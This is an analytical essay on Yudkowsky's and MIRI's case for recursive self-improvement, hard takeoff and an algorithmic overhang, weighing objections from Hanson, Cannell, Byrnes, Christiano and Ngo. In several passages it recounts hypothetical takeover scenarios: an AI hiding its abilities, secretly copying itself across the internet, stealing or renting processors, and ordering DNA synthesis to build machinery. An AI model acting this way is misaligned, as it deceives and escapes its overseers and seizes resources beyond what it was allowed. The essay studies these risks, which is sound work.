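# Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI on recursive self-improvement and an algorithmic overhang

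## What is recursive self-improvement, and why does Yudkowsky expect it to be fast?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves the methods by which it thinks, or builds a better successor, and the improved system then does the same again. The idea's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a series of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky argued at length, as he had for years, that this process could take an AI from about human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This transition is usually called takeoff. A takeoff too fast for people to respond to while it happens is called a hard takeoff, or FOOM, a word that imitates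 the sound of an explosion.

The idea is older than MIRI. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, this machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

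This is a good argument that a loop exists, but it doesn't show how strong the loop is. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, the next improvement is 2.5 percent, and the gains keep halving. Each machine would still improve on the last, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent better than the first.

Yudkowsky's prediction of fast self-improvement therefore also requires that large algorithmic gains remain, that an AI near human level can find them, and that each gain helps enough with the next for them to compound quickly. One of these could be true without the others. For example, enormous gains could remain but take a century of experiments to find. The 2008 arguments are mostly about the compounding.

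### Two kinds of overhang

Algorithmic overhang is the gap between what existing computers do with today's algorithms and what they could do with much better ones. Hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new AI could use immediately.

The second can set off the first. In a post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a mediocre self-improving AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, which calculates that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more computers. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes improvement only ten times faster, the fifty years become five. Each later improvement to the code also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it has a larger effect.

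"Algorithmic overhang" seems to be a later label than Yudkowsky's. In 2008 he used "hardware overhang" for both the hardware and algorithmic ideas, including the complaint that "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory". The newer phrase appears in a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, *Prediction: We are in an algorithmic overhang*, where commenters objected that the gap was already called hardware overhang. The terms are still used inconsistently. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* covers the case where enough hardware to run many powerful AIs exists by the time someone writes the software. *Computing overhang*, a LessWrong reference page, emphasizes new algorithms that exploit existing machines far better. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its writer asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they gave different answers.

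### What an AI could change that people could not

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a series of blog posts that MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky claimed that AI's abilities would probably rise suddenly, over weeks or hours, not years or decades.

Consider everything that has to happen before someone designs a bridge. Natural selection produces a brain. People with such brains work out science, which is knowledge about how to get knowledge. Science yields a theory of gravity, and an engineer applies it. Yudkowsky sorted these steps into levels, with the bridge at the bottom and whatever process shaped the brain's own algorithms at the top. In all of human history, he argued, nothing at the bottom has reached back to the top. Farming fed more people,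 some of them became specialists, and the specialists found better methods, but they did it with the same kind of brain. (He meant the rules by which a brain learns. Its individual connections obviously change whenever someone learns something.)

Now suppose an AI is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is a programming job, like writing a chess program, but the AI uses such an algorithm itself. If it finds a better one, it can improve itself by installing it, and then start its next job with a better memory.

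Two commenters raised objections. Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked what "better" meant, since a change might improve storage but worsen retrieval, or increase accuracy but reduce speed. He also expected few standard algorithms to improve much. Yudkowsky answered that a well-designed AI would know what its memory was for and could weigh such trade-offs on a common scale, but he conceded that an AI without that understanding would still depend on human programmers to help it improve. The other commenter, luzr, expected a working AI's code to be small and already well optimized, with the "mind" contained in a vast number of learned values that the AI could read no better than people can read a brain. luzr granted that such an AI might still build a better one from scratch. This was a shrewd guess for 2008, and it implies that recursive self-improvement would work through AIs building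 successors rather than editing themselves.

### Cascades, cycles and insight

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) explains why he expects jumps rather than a steady climb. In a cascade, one improvement opens the way to a different one, as when farming led to repeated trade, trade to debt records, and debt records to writing. A cycle is more regular because it repeats the same step, feeding the output back in as input, as when someone reinvests the interest on a bond. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easy to solve, as calculus did. Insights cascade but don't cycle, because repeating what Newton did wouldn't produce a calculus twice as powerful.

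Yudkowsky considers insight into AI itself the most important kind. He expected FOOM once an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Being able to tinker with its own source code wouldn't be enough. Until about then, he expected people to drive most of the progress. One commenter pointed out that this weakens the case for a hard takeoff, because if the explosion doesn't start until an AI can rewrite a textbook, people might get years or decades of warning.

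Yudkowsky's example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team finished a pile of uranium and graphite under a stadium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With layer 57 in place, the team gradually withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod. The radiation rose and levelled off after each step, until they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, which brought k to 1.0006, and the radiation kept climbing. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, so the intensity doubled fourteen times, rising about 16,000-fold.

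For an AI, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. If k stays constant below 1, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, including the first. That's 2 for k = 0.5, 10 for k = 0.9, and about 1,667 for k = 0.9994. The process then stops, whereas at k = 1.0006 it continues without end. A compiler (a program that translates code into a faster form) can compile itself, gain perhaps 50 percent in speed, and then never improve again, so its k is close to zero.

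But k only settles whether the process keeps going. How fast it goes depends on the length of each round. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons in a pile come late, from decaying fragments. Without those stragglers Fermi's pile had a k of 0.9946, so it could sustain itself only at their pace. With a k of 1.0006 on the prompt neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The AI counterpart of a late neutron is anything that has to wait for a new chip factory. Rewriting code and renting servers are prompt. (The present-day form of the idea drops new hardware altogether: in the software intelligence explosion that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses, better software alone drives accelerating progress while the stock of chips stays fixed.)

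The comparison between self-improving AI and a uranium pile has limits. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that an AI has to invent a new improvement each time, so nobody should expect a smooth curve with a calculable rate, and in 2013 he said he was not arguing by analogy. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* made the arguably sharper point that Fermi is the hero of the story because his model predicted, to within a layer, when the pile would go critical. Nobody in the debate had a comparable model for AI.

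Yudkowsky frames the general question as the size of the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He laid out three possibilities. If k is below 1, progress fizzles. People can build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, a million von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one, and life goes on much as before. If k is slightly above 1, AIs join the world economy, growth speeds up gradually, and people have some chance to react. If prompt k is far above 1, the first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its software, buys or steals servers, and far exceeds human ability before anyone needs to build a factory. Yudkowsky bets on the third, though by 2013 he allowed that the climb to superintelligence might take "months or years" as well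 as "days or seconds".

### Must it flatline or explode?

In his post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a process of improvement fed back into itself "should either flatline or blow up", because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

Simple equations can test this. Suppose an AI's ability y improves at the rate dy/dt = y^a, starting from y = 1. The exponent a measures how strongly the AI's current ability affects its rate of improvement.

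| a | Solution | Time taken by the first three doublings | y at t = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | y = (1 + t/2)^2 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | 3.8 |
| 1 | y = e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | y = 1/(1 − t/2)^2 | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 | 400 |

The last row is an explosion, with y infinite at t = 2, though in reality some physical limit would prevent that. The top row is a problem for Yudkowsky because it shows that recursion alone does not produce the dichotomy. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so growth slows in proportional terms but never stops. Ability reaches 36 at t = 10 and 2,601 at t = 100. This does not require fine tuning, because every value of a between 0 and 1 gives the same kind of curve.

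Yudkowsky nearly conceded this a few days later. In the comments on his *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he wrote that most AIs won't take off like a hockey stick, and that with sublinear returns the recursive version of a process will be slower than the original. The second claim isn't true in general. For example, ability that grows as the square root of time without recursion reaches 10 at t = 100. The top row of the table shows the recursive version.

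Yudkowsky's 2013 example of a fizzle is an AI that invests an amount of work w and gets back log(w). It adds that return to w and invests again, getting log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 100, the returns are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651, and after that they hardly change. They level off because each round adds only the latest return to the original 100. If the AI instead kept all its gains, and its total y grew at a rate of log(y), growth would start at 4.6 per unit of time and speed up from there. Growth stops altogether only if there is a ceiling or if gains come only once.

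The case for an explosion therefore has to rest on the returns themselves, and for these Yudkowsky appealed to history. Natural selection, pushing at a roughly constant rate, improved hominid brains with no visible slowdown. Human brains, staying roughly constant, produced technology that grew exponentially or a bit faster. If researchers with unchanging brains already make exponential progress, researchers who improve should do better. *Sustained Strong Recursion* applies this argument to computer chips. Suppose chip speeds double every 18 months and the engineers themselves run as software on the chips. After the first doubling, the next still takes them 18 months of their own time but only 9 calendar months, the one after that takes 4.5, and the whole series adds up to 36 months. In symbols, s = e^t becomes dy/dt = e^y, whose solution reaches infinity in finite time. Yudkowsky called the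 scenario unrealistic but used it to distinguish engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. He guessed that much faster computers would barely change chip progress for today's engineers, whereas chips from six doublings ahead would make engineers running on them do everything 64 times as fast.

### The objections

Phil Goetz, commenting on the 1 December post, disputed the argument from history. He argued that knowledge compounds only while it keeps spreading into new domains. Continued work on a single problem, such as cancer or faster chips, brings logarithmic returns, meaning that constant progress requires exponentially growing effort. By this reasoning, an AI that keeps working on how to improve itself would also get logarithmic returns, because it is working on a single problem.

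Michael Vassar replied that chips are a poor example for Goetz, since their output has doubled faster than the spending on them. Yudkowsky replied that a chess program searching the raw tree of moves needs exponentially more computing for each step up in rank, while people seem to improve roughly in line with hours of practice because they learn the regularities of the game. He took logarithmic returns to be the result of searching stupidly. He also asked Goetz to name an obstacle to rapid self-improvement that history hadn't already nearly ruled out and that an AI couldn't simply remove. Goetz still disagreed, writing that diminishing returns "exist and are powerful" and that anyone who thinks FOOM almost inevitable should produce equations with specific numbers. That demand seems fair, because the chess example shows that returns depend on the method of search, but not which kind of search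 AI research is. Only measurements of returns to research can settle that.

Hanson's objection was different. From past jumps in growth (animal brains, humans, farming, industry), he projected a next era in which the economy doubles in a week to a month. But he doubted that one small project would get there alone, or that self-improving AI was as new as Yudkowsky claimed. Tools have always helped to make better tools. Hanson pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If any group was going to get far ahead of the world by improving its own tools, it was this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

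Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips". His tools made his team a little better at making tools, but the gains were too small to sustain another round of improvement. Hanson replied that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new channels of growth, so the dispute depended on how similar those cases were to an AI redesigning itself. He added that factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating, which the table above supports. Yudkowsky thought that extrapolating the old trends meant choosing a description too coarse to show the new feedback loop. In 2013 he asked whether minds running a million times faster than ours would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. They surely wouldn't, but that shows only that the old trend would break, and gives no figure for the new one.

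Goetz asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gentle takeoff after saying that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard one. Yudkowsky replied that you may be unable to say where an asteroid will go and still know that the keyhole leading to Earth is small. He said he was predicting only that an AI will miss the narrow band of human timescales, improving either so slowly that it looks stuck or so fast that nobody can react.

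This is a better argument than the one about flatlining, because it still holds when returns diminish. In the top row of the table, a thousandfold gain takes about 75 times as long as the first doubling. If the first doubling takes an hour, the whole gain takes three days; if it takes a year, the whole gain takes 75 years. For the whole gain to take between one and fifty years, the first doubling has to take between about five days and eight months, which is a small part of the range of speeds at which a machine could conceivably improve itself.

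The early rounds of self-improvement are tied to human speed, though, so the speed isn't a random draw. As Goetz pointed out, humans do all the work on the AI at the start, possibly for many years, and for a time afterwards it still relies on the human economy to build its parts. This dependence acts much like the delayed neutrons that held Fermi's pile to a doubling every two minutes.

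## Why does he think much better algorithms remain to be found?

An AI can gain much from self-improvement only if it has a lot left to improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky lists four assumptions behind a hard takeoff. The first is that an AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors. The second is that it can make these gains with computing power it already has or can get quickly, without building chip factories. The third is that it can keep reinvesting the gains until it is far better than people at solving problems. The fourth is that it can turn this advantage into power over the physical world, starting from existing technology.

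His scenario begins with a project at a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government. Perhaps a breakthrough lets the AI redesign more of its own algorithms, or perhaps somebody with money runs existing algorithms on far more computing power than anyone has tried. Either way, it starts a run of improvements that doesn't level off. After anything from seconds to years, the AI can predict what shape a protein will fold into. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular machinery and then much faster processors. (Specialised AI has since largely solved protein-structure prediction, and no takeoff followed.)

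The AI favours software over factories because small, quick gains compound. Improving its ability by 0.1 percent every hour would multiply it about 6,300-fold in a year, compared with 100-fold for a project that takes a year to produce its gain. This works only if the small gains keep coming, so Yudkowsky needs reasons to think there are a great many of them.

### What evolution suggests

His main evidence is human ancestry. By his dates, 3.2 million years separate Australopithecus, an early upright-walking relative of ours, from Homo erectus, and another 1.8 million separate Homo erectus from us. If each step up in intelligence were ten times as hard as the last, progress should have slowed dramatically. He admits these fossils are arbitrary markers, but he thinks brain sizes, tools and campfires also show steady or slightly accelerating improvement.

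Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn Australopithecus into us, it would have happened much sooner.

The growth in brain size is still informative. A human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the spare energy would go to something else, such as the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so the better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

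For AI, this suggests that better algorithms make extra hardware more useful, and that a large gain in intelligence doesn't always need exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky says it doesn't give a rate. The effect may also have ended. Neanderthals possibly had larger brains than modern humans, so there probably hasn't been strong selection for brain size recently. If our brains have been evolving to use less energy, he accepts that either bigger brains now add less thinking or extra thinking now adds less to survival.

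He also argues that evolution improves organisms very slowly. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring than average. It has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and if it does, it takes around 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. For a 3 percent advantage among 500,000 individuals, that's 2 × 13.1/0.03, or about 875 generations, which is some 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. About 94 percent of such mutations die out before spreading that far.

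The same formula limits how far the returns on brain improvements can have diminished. If the advantage falls to 0.3 percent, the mutation has a 0.6 percent chance of spreading and needs 8,750 generations to do so. Evolution would have nearly stalled if each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before. Yudkowsky allows one exception. If everyone competes for the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in cleverness can bring many extra offspring, a benefit that an AI working on proteins doesn't get.

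Unlike evolution, engineers can picture a whole design and work backwards from a goal, which is why wheels are common in factories and extremely rare in animals. Yudkowsky therefore expects each step towards human intelligence to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. He would be astonished if people took 80 years to build an AI like Homo erectus and then another 90 to reach human level, because even chimpanzee brains share most of their architecture with ours.

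This is a decent argument that designers won't get stuck between ape and human intelligence, but it is weaker evidence of how fast they will progress. The 875 generations are the time one mutation takes to spread, while many others spread in parallel, so the figure doesn't measure how hard an engineer would find the same improvement. Yudkowsky grants that the difficulty could be distributed quite differently for engineers. A takeoff also happens above the human level, where there is no fossil evidence. For that range, he argues that nobody has given a reason why progress should become much harder just past us, and that psychology suggests our minds are poorly designed, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

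The fossil record is also subject to a selection effect. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone studying fossils lives on a planet where it did. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Robin Hanson, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares this to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have opened their locks at roughly even intervals, however much the locks differ in difficulty. By the same logic, very improbable steps in the evolution of intelligence should be spread across the billions of years of life on Earth, so the few million years from Australopithecus to us are too short to contain one.

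### How much thinking does humanity do?

Yudkowsky thinks the combined computing power of all human brains greatly overstates how much thinking people apply to any one problem, and so how much an AI would need to outdo humanity at research. Seven billion people, with 100 billion neurons each, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 firings a second, come to nearly 10^26 operations a second. But most people aren't scientists, and few scientists work on AI. Those who do must sleep, deal with bureaucracy, spend years learning what others already know, and explain their ideas through slow speech. John von Neumann's brain wasn't noticeably larger than average, so the same 10^26 operations a second could at least have supported seven billion people of his ability who could read one another's minds.

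Yudkowsky also thinks each brain wastes computation. The chess champion Garry Kasparov's brain performs perhaps 10^16 operations a second, but by 2013 a chess program using only 2.8 billion a second, over three million times fewer, played far better than he did. Taking all this together, Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match humanity's effective effort on the problems that matter for a takeoff.

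A rough calculation shows how much of that rests on the suspicion. Suppose 100,000 people work on AI algorithms for eight hours a day. Counting only their working hours reduces 10^26 operations a second to about 3 × 10^20. A top AI chip of 2023 performs around 10^15, so matching them would still take 300,000 chips, far more than a moderately well-funded project could buy. The rest of the reduction has to come from wasted computation within and between brains, which nobody has measured.

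Yudkowsky illustrates how much thinking power is lost when separate people work together with a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a World Team. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, guided by five strong players. The team played much better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky first took this to show that 10^18 synapses spread across people arguing with each other can lose to 10^14 in a single brain. He later added a note that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum, and that this weakens the evidence "substantially". It surely does, since Kasparov could use his opponents' analysis as well as his own.

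He makes a similar point about science, which in his view changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite vastly more scientists. If human bureaucracy and stubbornness held science back, an AI could escape them. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that AIs wouldn't gain much more from extra hardware than science gains from extra people if problems get harder as the easy ones run out, or if discoveries have to come one after another. He favours the first explanation, but says the sociology of science isn't his field.

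### Speed, rented computers and unused data

In 2008 Yudkowsky named several resources that a better algorithm could exploit at once. One was serial speed, the rate at which a machine can take successive steps. A processor then took about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, so anything a person does in a second involves at most 100 or so successive steps. He suspected that the brain's enormous parallelism mostly makes up for this slowness, and that a midsize cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person.

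Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in neuroscience and graphics chips, disagrees in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He points out that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it does one thing at a time. The AI systems that have worked are massively parallel, like the brain. This seems right, and by 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected raw hardware speed to matter much in a takeoff.

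The second resource was the computing power that an AI could rent or steal. Yudkowsky wrote that hominid brains took five million years to grow fivefold, whereas an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Cannell replies that if an AI needs one of the world's largest computers to train, there is no machine thousands of times larger for it to move to.

The third was data that people have gathered but not fully used. Yudkowsky later pictured a fast AI as a civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access, drawing every inference it can from what it receives. He conceded that some fields have to wait for their instruments, since astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. But he argued that most laboratories close at night, which implies that the researchers are the bottleneck. By this test, AI research now looks more like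 astronomy, because AI companies keep their chips running day and night.

### Could the human advantage be a one-time gain?

The fact that people have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't may be only weak evidence of what better brains can do. Cannell thinks humans without culture are not much smarter than apes. On his view, language joined brains into a network that could pass on knowledge, and AI can't repeat that transition because it can happen only once.

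Yudkowsky had set out a version of this objection in 2013. Going from passing on none of its knowledge to passing on 1 percent could matter far more to a species than going from 1 percent to 99 percent, because the first step allows knowledge to accumulate at all. He replied that, if so, the printing press shouldn't have made such a difference, since it came so long after speech and writing. He also doubted that a species as young as ours had already crossed every important threshold. People can't, for example, copy a skill from one head to another, rewrite their own code or expand onto new hardware. He added that every invention is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but that this is no reason to expect such gains to end with humans.

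A commenter on Cannell's essay objected that its arguments would also have ruled out humans pulling so far ahead of other animals. Cannell can answer that language made the difference. But software's ability to copy everything it has learned to a thousand other machines looks like a change of the same kind. If so, AIs could gain a great deal from working together even if nobody finds much better algorithms for each of them to use. That makes this a better argument for a takeoff than for an algorithmic overhang.

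### Is the brain already efficient?

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows, because neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out before they can fire again. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, calls this badly mistaken. He estimates that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. Making it a million times more efficient would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he considers too little for reliable computing with any practical technology.

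Other people who knew the physics disputed this, including DaemonicSigil in the reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Cannell helped pay for a prize contest on the question. His theory implied that sending one bit along a wire must take about 10 femtojoules per millimetre. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), one winner calculated that a commercial coaxial cable could do it with about 0.05 femtojoules per millimetre. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became "much more skeptical" of them.

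The energy question probably matters less than the effort spent on it would suggest. A commenter on Cannell's first essay pointed out that an AI's "brain" can be as big as a factory. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine that uses a thousand times the brain's 10 watts costs about a dollar an hour.

Cannell's argument about software is more relevant to an algorithmic overhang. He says evolution arrived at similar neural circuits in several separate lineages and AI researchers then rediscovered them, so a radically better design would have to be in an isolated part of the design space that both searches missed. He also compares AI to video games, where he says programmers such as John Carmack took only a few years to get nearly all the possible performance from each new generation of hardware. He argues that no genius will ever make a modern game run on an Atari.

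A reader asked Cannell why software couldn't go further in whatever direction Einstein's brain differs from an average one. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates such differences, and that none of the 100 billion people who have ever lived seems to have been ten times better than von Neumann. But this is evidence about the limits of human brains, and an AI can have a different design. Cannell also says in a footnote that he has found possible improvements of "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude, and that reaching powerful AI will use up much of this. So he accepts that there is a considerable overhang today but doubts that much of it will be left when a takeoff could begin.

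### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the biggest improvement is still to come. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" missing from today's large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. He expects that someone will eventually find it, and that training a human-level AI from scratch will then take something like one gaming graphics card. That's a thousandth of the computing that companies used to train language models in 2022.

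He cites the human brain as proof that such a method exists. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and its cortex repeats much the same structure about 100 million times. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets using this one design, without modification.

The brain shows that a general learner can manage with far less data. Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a lifetime, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, may have trained on a thousand times as many. But the brain may not need less computing. Cannell thinks a lifetime of human learning involves about as many operations as training GPT-4 did, because the brain is a much larger network learning from much less data. His estimate and Byrnes's differ by a factor of roughly a thousand, and nobody understands the cortex well enough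 to say whose is closer.

Byrnes argues that the method could be simple even though no one has found it yet, because simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He says researchers were also confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. He expects people to discover the method, with language models helping only as research tools, like Google.

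Byrnes guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, superintelligence will be at most 30 person-years of research and two years away. This is the weakest part of his case, because the basic recipe for a language model is also short, and it took years of work to get from it to today's systems. He replies that slow progress needs a bottleneck, and he can't think of one.

He expects a fast takeoff even without recursive self-improvement, which would only make it faster. He thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI becoming good at AI research, because whatever makes an AI good at that will already have made it good at everything else.

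## How did the case change once AI came from large training runs?

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would read its own source code, understand it and write something better. Instead, engineers now write a fairly short training program, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well or wins at a game. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (mostly weights), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, according to MIRI's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky's 2025 book. Neither people nor the model itself can read the weights as a programmer reads code. A model asked to write itself a better memory has no memory routine to look up and replace.

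The training program is still ordinary code, though, which an AI can rewrite. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several kinds of software that AI could improve, including training algorithms, enhancements added after training, and methods for using computing power while a model runs. Some of these can help an existing model, for instance by having it make several attempts and keep the best, but a better training algorithm helps only the next model. The commenter luzr guessed something close to this in 2008, that AIs would improve by building successors.

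Training a successor takes time, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the time needed for each round of the feedback loop as neglected and pivotal. Suppose each new model takes three months to train and is twice as good at AI research as the last. A thousandfold gain then takes ten rounds, or two and a half years. A company that doubled its training efficiency could finish a round in six weeks, but only if it used the gain to train the same model faster instead of training a stronger one. Training runs slow the feedback loop much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile, though the delay is much shorter than it would be for building a chip factory.

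By 2021 Yudkowsky's examples also involved successors. In one, from an exchange with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an AI inside a company such as DeepMind helps to build smaller AIs. The company sets the next version to work on itself, and it produces a better builder of AIs. The excited staff give that builder ten times as much computing power, and it builds an AI general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities. This AI sets up a secret version of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals processors, runs experiments and reaches superintelligence. Yudkowsky offered this only as a possibility that nobody had ruled out. The story requires experiments and a lot of hardware, but it doesn't require an AI to understand its weights.

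### Scaling came first

The exchange is from a series of chat transcripts that MIRI published in late 2021. In another, a conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writing relied too much on a powerful abstraction, optimisation repeatedly applied to itself, and paid too little attention to how messy such abstractions become in the real world. Ngo thought Christiano had made a strong case that AI would advance a great deal before self-improvement took over.

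Yudkowsky admitted that while arguing with Hanson he had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to become powerful, and had missed a boring one that came first, which was to use 10,000 specialised chips on a problem and actually make progress. He compared this to a start-up with a theory about serving a million users that fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app. The company never reaches the problem its theory is about, but that doesn't make the theory wrong or messy. He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how AI could go far beyond human level, not how it would reach that level.

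Yudkowsky's 2008 posts mostly support him on this, since in them he expected people to drive most of the progress until an AI could do AI theory itself. Ngo replied that arguing that self-improvement is important also means assuming that nothing else will make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo added that anyone told in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have become less confident that self-improvement was the thing to study.

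Scaling changes how a takeoff would begin. As Cannell argued, an AI that already needs one of the world's largest computers has less to gain from stealing more computing power. People have also had years to study its weaker predecessors.

### Slightly worse AI

Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. He thought AI would at some point double the overall speed of AI research, even with every human bottleneck included, then double it again perhaps six months later and again three months after that. AI should overtake people at this work when it is about as fast as they are, so he expected it to take roughly a year, not weeks, to become twice as useful around that point. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds.

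Continuous progress can still be very fast. If one doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into a single year. Christiano rejects the idea of a jump from AI that hardly matters to AI that can take over the world.

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year it takes about 23 years.

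Yudkowsky expected the economy to fail this test. His main prediction was that growth would stay at about 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly died. He thought regulation, slow adoption and bureaucracy would keep early AI from changing the economy much. For example, we can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would hardly speed up its release. These delays are also a good reason to doubt the test, because slow adoption by governments and firms could keep world output from meeting the four-year doubling even if AI research speeds up as gradually as Christiano expects.

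Yudkowsky's direct reply to the argument about mediocre AI was that a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 leads to something very different from a factor of 1.001. The two processes do end up far apart, but they look almost the same for a long time. With a factor of 1.001, the number of new improvements per round takes 693 rounds to double, which is nearly two years if a round lasts a day. For a sudden takeoff, the factor has to rise well above 1 quickly, or the rounds have to be very short.

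He also appealed again to human evolution, saying that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our brain technology but nothing like 10 percent of our effect on the world. Similarly, he said, no one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano had answered in his essay that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thought this missed what the human case shows about possible minds, since a fairly small change to a chimpanzee's design unlocked a huge range of abilities at once.

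I think the human case shows that such changes exist, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find nothing very useful before they find one. Yudkowsky himself noted that GPT-3 had a shallow kind of generality unlike any animal's. Christiano predicted that a series of crappy coding assistants, each slightly less crappy than the last, would speed up programming a great deal before any takeoff, which fairly describes the years that followed.

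### What AlphaGo and EfficientZero showed

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky saw this as a clear case of modest technical novelty breaking the trend. Christiano thought Yudkowsky exaggerated the break and proposed judging it by plotting playing strength against time or research spending. He guessed that the shift from lone programmers to a large DeepMind team would explain much of the jump, though he admitted that he didn't know the history in detail. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI before a takeoff, so he doubted that one team could pull so far ahead again just by spending more than anyone had before.

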